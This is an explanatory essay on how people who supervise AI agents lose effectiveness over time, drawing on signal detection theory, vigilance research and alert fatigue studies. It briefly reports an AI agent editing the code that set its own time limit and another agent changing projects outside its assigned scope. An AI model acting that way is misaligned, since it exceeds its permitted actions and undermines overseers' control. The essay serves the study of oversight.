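# How long supervision of AI agents changes the people who do it

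## Supervising AI agents and what counts as drift

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans how to reach it, and carries out the plan in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. Unlike a chatbot that only returns answers, it can run commands, edit files and send messages. Many agents work under a supervisor, a person who approves, watches or reviews the agent's actions and can stop or reverse them. Often the supervisor is also the user, who wants the work done and has to check it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list this double role among the things that make supervision hard.

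People who supervise AI agents for weeks or months may come to notice fewer faults. They may also come to accept actions they would once have stopped. Both changes let more faulty actions through, so they look much alike from outside. An organization that wants to reverse the change needs to know which one it has, because a rest break won't help a supervisor who has decided that a fault is acceptable.

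### What a supervisor does in a working day

The fullest accounts of the daily work come from software developers describing their own habits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025, twelve of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers began supervising before the agent did anything. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted a plan with it, and cut large jobs into pieces small enough to test. Some spent hours on this preparation, while others accepted the default settings and started right away.

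While an agent is running, its supervisor gets approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse a single action, such as running a command or changing a file, before the agent takes it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most (76.6%) said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee said blanket permission was appealing because otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

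A supervisor can also watch the run, reading the log or the agent's written reasoning as it appears and stepping in when something looks wrong. It is unclear how often supervisors do this. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did, perhaps because they handed over such small tasks that a glance was enough. They noticed problems through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, by contrast, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 40.2% said they let it run with little monitoring (respondents could choose several answers). The two studies used different samples, a year apart. People can also interrupt an agent occasionally without watching it. One of the twelve AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) scrolled through YouTube while the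 agent worked.

Dhanorkar's interviewees talked most about the next step, reviewing finished work. The developer opens the list of changes, goes through it file by file and runs tests. One interviewee reads and approves "every single line" when the code belongs to a larger system, while another is content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The review starts again whenever the agent corrects something, because the correction may have changed other files.

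The record that a supervisor has to review can be very long. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The final result may also give the supervisor no reason to open the record. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory averages the values for each fly and then averages across flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result, "numerically right but methodologically wrong", fell within tolerance, and the agent passed until the team went through its steps.

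### Why safety still depends on this person

Automated checks now do part of the supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that replaces most approval prompts in that coding agent for individual and team subscribers, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands, while human testers had stopped only 13.6% of them. This result makes it reasonable to ask why a person should still review the agent's actions.

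The person still decides the remaining 11%. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

An agent can also drift from what the user wanted while staying within its permissions. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does. Their example is the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code that set the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing before release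 leaves gaps, because nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that some errors are irreversible by the time anyone reads the output. They conclude that people must judge the agent's actions during the run. Their argument does show that the actions must be judged then, but a classifier can do much of that work. The supervisor still has to decide when the classifier is unsure or the question is what the user meant, so it matters whether the supervisor is still the person who started the job.

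### Four outcomes and two numbers

Signal detection theory is the standard psychological account of how people pick out a signal from noise. Applied to supervision, it sorts every decision into one of four outcomes. Objecting to a faulty action is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Objecting to a sound action is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection, so called because the supervisor rejects the idea that something is wrong. The catch rate is the share of faulty actions the supervisor objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions the supervisor objects to.

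The approval rate is the figure companies can most easily get from their logs, but it is neither of these. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, but a perfect supervisor would approve about as many if the agent were mostly harmless.

The theory supposes that each action leaves the supervisor with an impression of how wrong it looks, which one can picture as a position on a line. Impressions vary, so sound actions form one bell curve along the line and faulty actions another, further to the right. In the simplest version both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between their centres is the sensitivity, written d′ ("dee-prime"), and it expresses how well the supervisor tells faulty actions from sound ones. The supervisor objects whenever the impression lies to the right of a certain point. That point is the response threshold, written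 c, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. It expresses how much evidence of a fault the supervisor needs before objecting. The two rates follow, in the form given by Lages (2024), in *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses*:

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84%, Φ(−1) is 16% and Φ(−2) is 2.3%. When c is zero, a higher d′ means more hits and fewer false alarms. A higher c means fewer objections overall, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

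Anyone who knows which actions were faulty and which ones the supervisor objected to can calculate the catch rate and false-alarm rate, and from them d′ and c. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives the formulas d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate) and c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where z is the inverse of Φ.

Researchers have begun to describe AI supervision in these terms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for cues, which people miss when the interface is poor, when they have too little time, or when they lack attention, motivation or training. All of these would lower d′. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies d′ and c to overseers that accept or reject recommendations, though its overseers are language models. It considers whether a long, rigorous-looking account of the reasoning behind a recommendation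 makes errors harder to tell from sound work, which would lower d′, or only makes the overseers more doubtful, which would lower c.

Giving the two curves equal spread is a simplification. Faulty actions probably vary more than sound ones, since some are blatant and some nearly invisible, and Lages notes that models with unequal spread usually give less biased estimates. The equal-spread version is enough for the argument below.

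### One fall in the catch rate, three causes

A supervisor who starts with d′ = 2 and c = 0 stops 84 of every 100 faulty actions and objects to 16 of every 100 harmless ones. If the same supervisor stops only 50 of every 100 faulty actions some months later, at least three things could explain the drop.

| What changed | d′ | c | Catch rate | False alarms on harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
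| Nothing yet | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| The threshold rose | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity fell | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% |
| The standard moved | 2, by the new standard | 0, by the new standard | 50% | 16% |

If the supervisor's threshold for objecting rose, they can spot faults as well as before but want to be surer before they object. They let more faults through, but they also object less often when nothing is wrong, so false alarms drop from 16% to 2.3%. This drop shows that a higher threshold is why more faults get through.

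If sensitivity fell, faulty actions have come to look more like sound ones. The supervisor still objects to anything that looks odder than 84% of harmless actions do, so false alarms stay where they were. (The threshold goes from 0 to 0.5 only because c counts from the midpoint between the curves, and the midpoint has moved.)

The remaining cause is that the supervisor comes to regard some faults as normal, even though they can see them as well as before. Suppose this happens with one kind of fault, such as changes to projects outside the assigned one, that makes up half of all faults. The supervisor still stops 84% of the other faults, but objects to the out-of-project changes only 16% of the time, the same rate as for harmless actions. Overall, they stop 50% of faults (half of 84 plus half of 16), while false alarms on actions that were harmless all along remain at 16%.

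An analyst with the records of the last two supervisors could not tell them apart. Both sets show a 50% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate, so working backward gives d′ = 1 and c = 0.5 for each, even though the supervisor whose standard changed has lost no ability. Sorting the missed faults by kind would give a hint but not settle the question, because some kinds are also harder to see than others.

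Even a raised threshold can be detected only if there were enough false alarms at the start for a drop to show. *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 paper on long monitoring tasks, points out that when false alarms start near zero, a stricter threshold can't be distinguished from a loss of sensitivity. Approval prompts also produce few false alarms. If users refuse 3% of prompts and most prompts are harmless, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless prompts they refuse, cannot be much above 3%.

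### The rested-supervisor test

To tell whether a supervisor has lost sensitivity or changed their standard, someone has to wait until the supervisor has rested, show them an action they let through, tell them plainly what it does, and ask whether it is acceptable.

Once someone points out a fault, a supervisor who has lost sensitivity will call the work unacceptable, because they had only missed the fault. A supervisor whose threshold has risen will also call it unacceptable, because they now have all the evidence they needed. A supervisor whose standard has moved will still accept the work. The threshold is how sure a supervisor must be that a fault is present, while the standard is what they would count as a fault when rested, informed and looking directly at the case.

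Vigilance drift is a lasting fall in a supervisor's catch rate while their standard stays the same. Value drift is a lasting change in the standard. Both can happen at once.

People who supervise agents sometimes miss a fault and sometimes notice one but accept it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve people use a web-browsing agent. In six runs of a task comparing aquarium ticket prices, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of the participants noticed. On another task, a participant asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, received five of the six, noticed the gap and called the result "probably good enough". A log would record an accepted error in each case. The sessions lasted one hour, so neither case is drift, but the test is meant to distinguish missing a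 fault from accepting one.

The test needs a baseline. A yes shows value drift only if the same person would have said no earlier, so someone must ask them the same question at the start. The task must also stay the same. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people revise what they want as they go, for instance by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu, and this isn't evidence that their standards have dropped.

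Very different people also count as cases of vigilance drift under this test. One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues knowingly skipped checks, said "I know it is not good", and called it a problem of discipline. Another user thought they might not realize, when busy, that they had stopped thinking. Both keep their standard, but they would need different help. A less clear case is a supervisor who still calls the action unacceptable but minds it less than before, and so no longer objects when in doubt. Their threshold has risen because their values have shifted a little. Asking how serious the fault is, as well as whether it is acceptable, would catch some of these cases. People may also give an examiner the answer that sounds right.

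### When the change is sound

A lower catch rate can be a reasonable response to an agent that has become more reliable. Locke and Robinson give the best threshold as c = ln β / d′. In the supervisor's case, β is the odds that an action is sound, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. Suppose that d′ is 2, that one action in ten is faulty, and that a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Then β is 9 × 1/9 = 1 and ln β is 0, so the best threshold is 0, where the supervisor in the example began. If the agent improves until only about one action in 68 is faulty, the best threshold rises to 1 and the catch rate falls to 50%. In 1,000 actions the supervisor now misses about 7 faults, down from 16, because the agent makes fewer of them.

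The rested-supervisor test cannot show whether a supervisor had good reason to relax, because even one who did will still call the missed actions unacceptable. Judging that requires knowing how often the agent really fails and how much harm its failures do. Vigilance drift therefore refers to a change in the supervisor, whether or not the change is a mistake. The same is true of value drift. A developer who comes to accept file deletions after the company has set up reliable backups has changed their standard and is probably right to do so.

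Supervisors estimate an agent's reliability from the faults they notice. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many of them had been active throughout, running generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. A supervisor who misses silent defects will conclude that the agent is doing well, and will think better of it the more defects they miss.

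### Minutes, weeks and years

Detection tends to decline during a single long watch, and researchers disagree about why. The 2025 review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports the view that much of the decline is a shift in the threshold for reporting a signal, with sensitivity largely intact. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field also from 2025, describes a proposal that the cause depends on the pace of events, with sensitivity falling when they come fast and the threshold rising when they come slowly. None of this evidence comes from people supervising AI agents. A supervisor who tires every afternoon will let faults through every afternoon, but if a night's sleep repairs the loss, it is not drift as defined here, because it does not last.

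Habits form over weeks and months. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. About three quarters of the sample had used such tools for between six months and two years. This evidence is direct, but it relies on memory and a single questionnaire, and nobody measured these people's catch rates over time. It also doesn't separate the two kinds of drift. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, found that the requests were all similar, and then "stopped caring". This could mean that the person no longer looked at the requests or no longer minded them.

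Supervisors can also lose skill over years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of automated systems wears away the abilities that supervision needs. Their position paper draws much of its support from older automation and other uses of AI. Few people have supervised agents for long enough to test this claim; 19.1% of Salerno's respondents had more than two years' experience with AI assistants of any kind. Lost skill would also complicate the rested-supervisor test. A developer who has forgotten why a command is dangerous may still call it acceptable after being told exactly what it does, which would look like a changed standard. The tester therefore has to explain the action's possible consequences as well as what it does.

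## Loss of attention during long monitoring

During the Second World War, British aircrew who watched radar screens for German submarines missed more of them the longer a patrol went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. Psychologists call this fall in detection during a watch the vigilance decrement. Almost all the evidence on it comes from laboratory tasks and older jobs such as radar monitoring, baggage screening and reading mammograms, so applying it to people who supervise AI agents is an inference.

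### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he reduced radar watching to a very simple task. Shalev describes it in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface like a clock hand, one step each second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and the observer had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour rest between them.

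*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review written with tank crews in mind, describes a two-hour experiment in which detection dropped by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. A half hour of rest fully restored performance. In later experiments by other researchers, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

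Mackworth also tried to motivate his observers. He told one group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then. This made no difference. Another group waited for a telephone message, and when it came after an hour, encouraging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. The call may have worked because it encouraged them or because it interrupted a dull task, and the experiment can't separate the two.

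### Why detection falls

One explanation is that telling a rare signal from its background is hard work, and that the mental resources for it run down faster than they recover. Another is that the task demands too little, so people get bored and either carry on mindlessly or think about something else. A more recent group of theories denies that anything runs out. It holds that people keep weighing, mostly without being aware of it, what they gain by staying on the task against what else they could be doing, and that their effort shifts to whatever seems more rewarding. These accounts lead to different expectations:

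| Explanation | Breaks | A harder task | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources run down | Complete rest helps most | Steeper decline | Little help once resources are low |
| Too little demand, mind-wandering | Any change of activity helps | Shallower decline, if it keeps people engaged | Help if they make the task more interesting |
| Effort shifts to better uses | Help if people return more willing to work | Depends on whether the task seems more worthwhile or only more tiring | Help for as long as they matter to the person |

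All three accounts can explain why breaks help, so comparing different kinds of break is more informative. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted a visual monitoring task with complete rest for some participants and with other tasks for others. Complete rest helped most. If boredom were the only cause, a change of task should have helped about as much.

The evidence conflicts on how task difficulty affects attention over time. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies in which harder tasks produced a steeper decline, especially after lost sleep, and others in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once. In one experiment, performance fell under both low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load, though this result has not always been replicated. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention,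 Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) measured the workload and stress people felt during two kinds of vigilance task. They concluded that people's performance declined because their capacity for effortful attention was limited, not simply because they had disengaged.

People's minds wander more the longer they keep watch. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance* reports that off-task thoughts increased from the first block of a task to the second and then levelled off, much as detection falls early and then flattens. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) tracked 310 students over ten minutes and found that performance declined as off-task thoughts became more frequent. Mind-wandering may have caused the misses, or the students' minds may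 have wandered because they were tired and could no longer keep up.

Rewards help only briefly. Interest seems to help more. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes recent studies in which the minds of more motivated or interested participants wandered less and their vigilance declined less. Feedback also helps. In an 18-minute task from *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standardized units without feedback and by 0.40 with it.

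These results are hard to reconcile with the view that resources run down, because a reward doesn't replenish them. One proposed explanation is that the brain keeps a reserve of glycogen, a stored form of glucose, and draws on it only when the task seems important enough. The evidence for this is still thin. A related theory, ego depletion, holds that all acts of self-control and decision draw on one limited store, but large replication projects across many laboratories have found an effect close to zero. The vigilance decrement doesn't depend on that theory, since people miss more signals whatever the cause, but the replications are a reason to be wary of attributing a supervisor's afternoon misses to depleted willpower.

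Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains all the evidence. The mixed result on task difficulty is probably the most useful finding for anyone designing a supervisor's job, because supervisors could get bored if the work is made easier or worn out if it is made harder.

### Sensitivity, threshold or not looking

Researchers have argued about whether long monitoring lowers a watcher's sensitivity (d′) or raises their response threshold (c). *The vigilance decrement* covers the debate from its start in 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported a rising threshold with no loss of sensitivity. That same year, Jane Mackworth and a colleague reported a loss of sensitivity in people watching a clock hand that occasionally paused.

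In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile them. He argued that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. He tested this with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listeners had to notice a tone inside a burst of noise, and others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Everyone's hits and false alarms declined over 45 minutes, as they would if thresholds rose. Sensitivity fell only in the group that heard fast tones and had to remember the standard. A supervisor who checks a stream of actions against instructions given an hour ago has a task closer to that group's than to the others'.

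But a 1995 analysis by See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in most of them, across many kinds of task. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many of these losses might be illusory, because a rising threshold for reporting a target looks like lost sensitivity when false alarms are already near zero. To get more false alarms, they asked people to pick out the names of four-legged creatures and included some creatures without four legs. On the creature names alone, the threshold rose but sensitivity did not change. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature.

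Supervisors may also miss faults because they aren't looking at all. Suppose a supervisor with d′ = 2 and c = 0 reads 60% of approval prompts and approves the rest unread. The catch rate falls from 84% to 50%, and false alarms fall from 16% to about 9.5%. The usual formulas then give a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about 0.65. The supervisor appears to have become less able to see faults and more reluctant to object, even though neither has changed on the prompts they read.

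Newer analyses separate lapses of this kind from changes in threshold and sensitivity by using signals of different strengths and plotting how often people report each one. A higher threshold shifts the curve toward stronger signals, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. Lower sensitivity flattens the curve. Lapses lower its top, because someone who isn't looking misses even the most obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found all three changes. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied it to a larger set of data, they found lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. In a 2026 paper, McCarley and others also found changes in threshold, lapses and guessing, "but not sensitivity".

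The evidence therefore now favors higher thresholds and lapses of attention as explanations, though *The vigilance decrement* warns against ruling out lost sensitivity in every task. If lapses also cause much of the problem in supervision, supervisors will miss some obvious faults as well as subtle ones, and making faults more conspicuous on the screen will help only while someone is looking at it.

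### Outside the laboratory

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is iatrogenic, a medical word for harm caused by treatment. In his view, experimenters produce it by making people watch something they didn't choose and have no reason to care about. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that similar declines appear in studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring.

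The largest set of field data gives Hancock some support. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme, read by 360 experts who set their own pace and chose their own breaks. The share of cancers they caught did not fall over 200 cases without a break, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case, mostly because of fewer false alarms. The experts also sped up, from 74 seconds a case to 55. Their ability to tell cancers from healthy scans (d′) held steady, but they needed stronger evidence before calling a woman back.

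Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of loss of attention during monitoring in real work. A brief wartime report on radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators did not find one. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and take breaks when they liked caught as many simulated threats as colleagues on 20-minute shifts. In Norway, radiologists' cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first hundred cases of a session, and their false alarms fell by 19%.

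When people judge cases in sequence, changes in the cases can also look like fatigue. In 2011 Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that Israeli parole judges granted parole less and less often as a session went on, and more often again after a meal break. Many people took this as proof of decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions wears down the ability to make more of them. Critics pointed out that the cases did not come in random order, and that prisoners without lawyers, who had poorer chances anyway, tended to come last. This objection doesn't apply to the mammography data, because in one arm of the trial two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went along.

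The higher threshold did not measurably reduce the number of cancers the English experts found, probably because they call back so many women that those they stop calling back late in a session have only the faintest signs. Supervisors of AI agents may be less able to raise their threshold without missing more problems. With d′ at 2, raising c from −1 to −0.5 lowers the catch rate from 98% to 93% and the false alarm rate from 50% to 31%. Raising c by the same amount from 1 to 1.5 lowers the catch rate from 50% to 31%, but the false alarm rate only from 2.3% to 0.6%. Claude Code users approve the great majority of permission prompts, so they are probably nearer the second case.

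Rest undoes much of this change. The mammography experts called back about 5% of women at the start of a working day. After a break of 20 minutes or more, they resumed at about 4.7%, a partial recovery, and by the next morning they were back to about 5%. Because a night's rest reverses this decline, it is not vigilance drift, though breaks or rotation may still help with it.

### A supervisor of ten agents

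The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection over time, whatever the cause. Boredom doesn't fully explain it, because busy people can show it too. Someone with ten agents running has a new log entry or approval prompt to deal with every few seconds and no time to be bored, but may still miss more as time goes on.

Studies in which people watch several displays at once disagree about how often attention declines. The National Academies review describes an experiment by Harry Jerison in which people watching three displays began to miss more signals almost immediately after the first one. Jack Adams and colleagues found little or no decline when people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours, although these people missed many signals throughout. In a 1978 study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people watched a simulated air traffic screen with 16 aircraft for two hours and took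 longer and longer to notice changes.

Some features of supervising ten agents should make the loss of attention worse. People miss more signals when events come fast, and also when they come at irregular intervals, because they can't rest between them. When a signal could appear in any of several places, people watch the most likely places and neglect the others, so a supervisor may watch the agent that failed yesterday and miss what a usually reliable one is doing. Other features may protect the supervisor. A log line scrolls out of view, and is as easy to miss as a brief skip of Mackworth's pointer, but an approval prompt stays on the screen, as a mammogram does, so the supervisor can take as long as they need. People do better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace, but with ten agents waiting, the supervisor may have little real control over it.

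Comparing such a supervisor's catch rate early and late in the same shift, on faults of similar difficulty, would test for a vigilance decrement. The results from Adams's observers suggest that the rate could instead be poor from the first minute and stay poor. In that case the supervisor has too much to watch, and a break won't help. Even a falling rate would not prove a vigilance decrement, since a drop after some fifty approval prompts may reflect alert fatigue.

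### When faults are rare

Observers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, from the start of the session. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It differs from the vigilance decrement in both timing and the kind of task. In a classic vigilance experiment, the signal appears only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the image in low-prevalence experiments stays in view until the observer decides to move on.

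Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, by varying how often a target appeared in a search task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, observers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. Targets are often even rarer in real screening, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put their share well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

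Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found it in radiologists and in officers of the TSA, the US agency that screens air passengers. In one covert operation at airports, screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% in such tests. It's unclear how much the rarity of targets contributed to these misses, because nobody ran the same test with common targets, and the mock threats may have been unusually well hidden.

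Much of the effect comes from people needing stronger evidence before they report a target, which is partly sensible because there are fewer targets to miss. In a thousand displays, Wolfe's observers would miss about 35 of 500 targets when half the displays had one, and about 3 of 10 when one in a hundred did. But people also search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. A supervisor of AI agents who adapts in this way may never open the file that contains the fault.

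Rest probably would not cure this, because the faults are just as rare the next morning. If an agent improves over several months, its supervisor may catch a smaller and smaller share of the remaining faults without being tired or changing their standard. That would be vigilance drift, and it might outlast the conditions that caused it. The National Academies review cites several experiments in which people trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, no matter how common signals were in the test. Those experiments covered laboratory sessions, not months of work. If the same happens on the job, a supervisor who has spent half a year with an agent that almost never fails could be slow to notice when an update makes it fail more often.

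## Alert fatigue and approval fatigue

People with alert fatigue pay less attention to warnings or requests because they get many of them and few matter. Much of the research on it comes from hospitals and clinics, where computers warn staff about drug interactions and remind them of overdue vaccines and tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which clinicians dismissed 49% to 96% of such alerts.

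People who supervise AI agents get a similar stream of approval prompts. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

A clinical alert is a warning that something may be wrong, so it can be false. An approval prompt is only a request for permission, which can be needless but not false. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has learned that most prompts are needless.

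### Overload, habituation and distrust

People can stop responding to alerts for quite different reasons, though the 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* treats alert fatigue as "a unified construct". Under overload, there are so many alerts that nobody can pick out the important ones. Under habituation, people respond less to an alert because it keeps coming back, even if they have plenty of time for it. Under learned distrust, people find that an alert is usually wrong or useless and stop acting on it, sometimes deliberately.

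| | The response falls with | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | The number of alerts competing for attention | Fewer alerts at a time |
| Habituation | The number of times the person has seen an alert that looks the same | A new look, or time away from the alert |
| Learned distrust | The share of past alerts that turned out false or useless | More accurate alerts |

If people respond less to an alert over time, that doesn't show whether they have become used to seeing it or have learned that it is often useless, because the people who have seen it most often have also had the most chances to find it useless.

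### What clinical records show

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate overload from habituation using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received roughly 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. They accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts, so the acceptance rate had little room to fall. The reminders are more useful for detecting a decline, since a typical clinician accepted about 19% of them.

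For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, but the number of patients they saw and visits they handled made no difference. This only partly fits overload as the cause, because overload should also lower acceptance as work increases. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning ones the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

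If habituation were the cause, clinicians would accept a new reminder often at first and less often later. Ancker and colleagues call this desensitization, by which they mean a weaker response to an alert, not a weaker moral reaction. They followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. It probably dropped because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. But six reminders are not many, and an earlier randomized study found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

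The result on repeated reminders is harder to interpret. Ancker and colleagues treat repeated reminders as uninformative and therefore as adding to overload, but repetition also produces habituation. A third possibility is that the clinician has already made up their mind about the patient. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 87.9% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it the first time. Someone who has decided that a patient doesn't need a test may be paying full attention when they dismiss the reminder again. Nobody checked which dismissals were medically sound, so we know that clinicians accepted fewer reminders but not whether they made more mistakes.

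The evidence for learned distrust comes mostly from other studies. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them found mostly negative effects. Staff who got many false alarms began to ignore alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes switched them off. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) had stopped responding to alerts and said they were too poor to rely on, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

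Removing useless alerts can be a misleading test of distrust, because the override rate can fall even if people respond to the remaining alerts as they did before. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before irrelevant ones were removed and 86% afterwards. Suppose the hospital removed half of all alerts and the pharmacists had always overridden those. Of every 100 original alerts, 50 would remain and the pharmacists would still accept 7, so the override rate would fall to 86% without any change in their behavior.

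The clinical records suggest that several prompts arriving together are worse for people who supervise AI agents than a long day's work. This is an inference, because the records come from one group of clinics and cover a different kind of message.

### Habituation to security warnings

Computer security researchers can isolate habituation better because they can change how a warning looks without changing how often it is right. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning, and further after that.

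For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each person saw 40 different warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed in color, symbol or animation. People's eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the five days, more slowly for the warnings that changed.

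Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment to test whether people who look less at warnings also disobey them more. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three Android apps every weekday, using an app store they believed was unconnected to the researchers. Before each download, a screen listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app with one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording through the microphone at any time, and had tested them on the list. The students saw only about five of these screens a day, yet the share of risky apps they refused fell from 87% to 64%.

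The fall was steeper for students whose permission screens always looked the same (from 87% to 55%) than for those whose screens kept changing (from 87% to 76%). The appearance of the screens probably explains why the groups ended 21 points apart. Some students may also have learned to distrust the warnings, because nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, but this was equally true of both groups and cannot easily explain the gap. The 11-point fall in the group with changing screens is more ambiguous, since those students may have learned to distrust the warnings, got used to the changes, or grown tired of the task.

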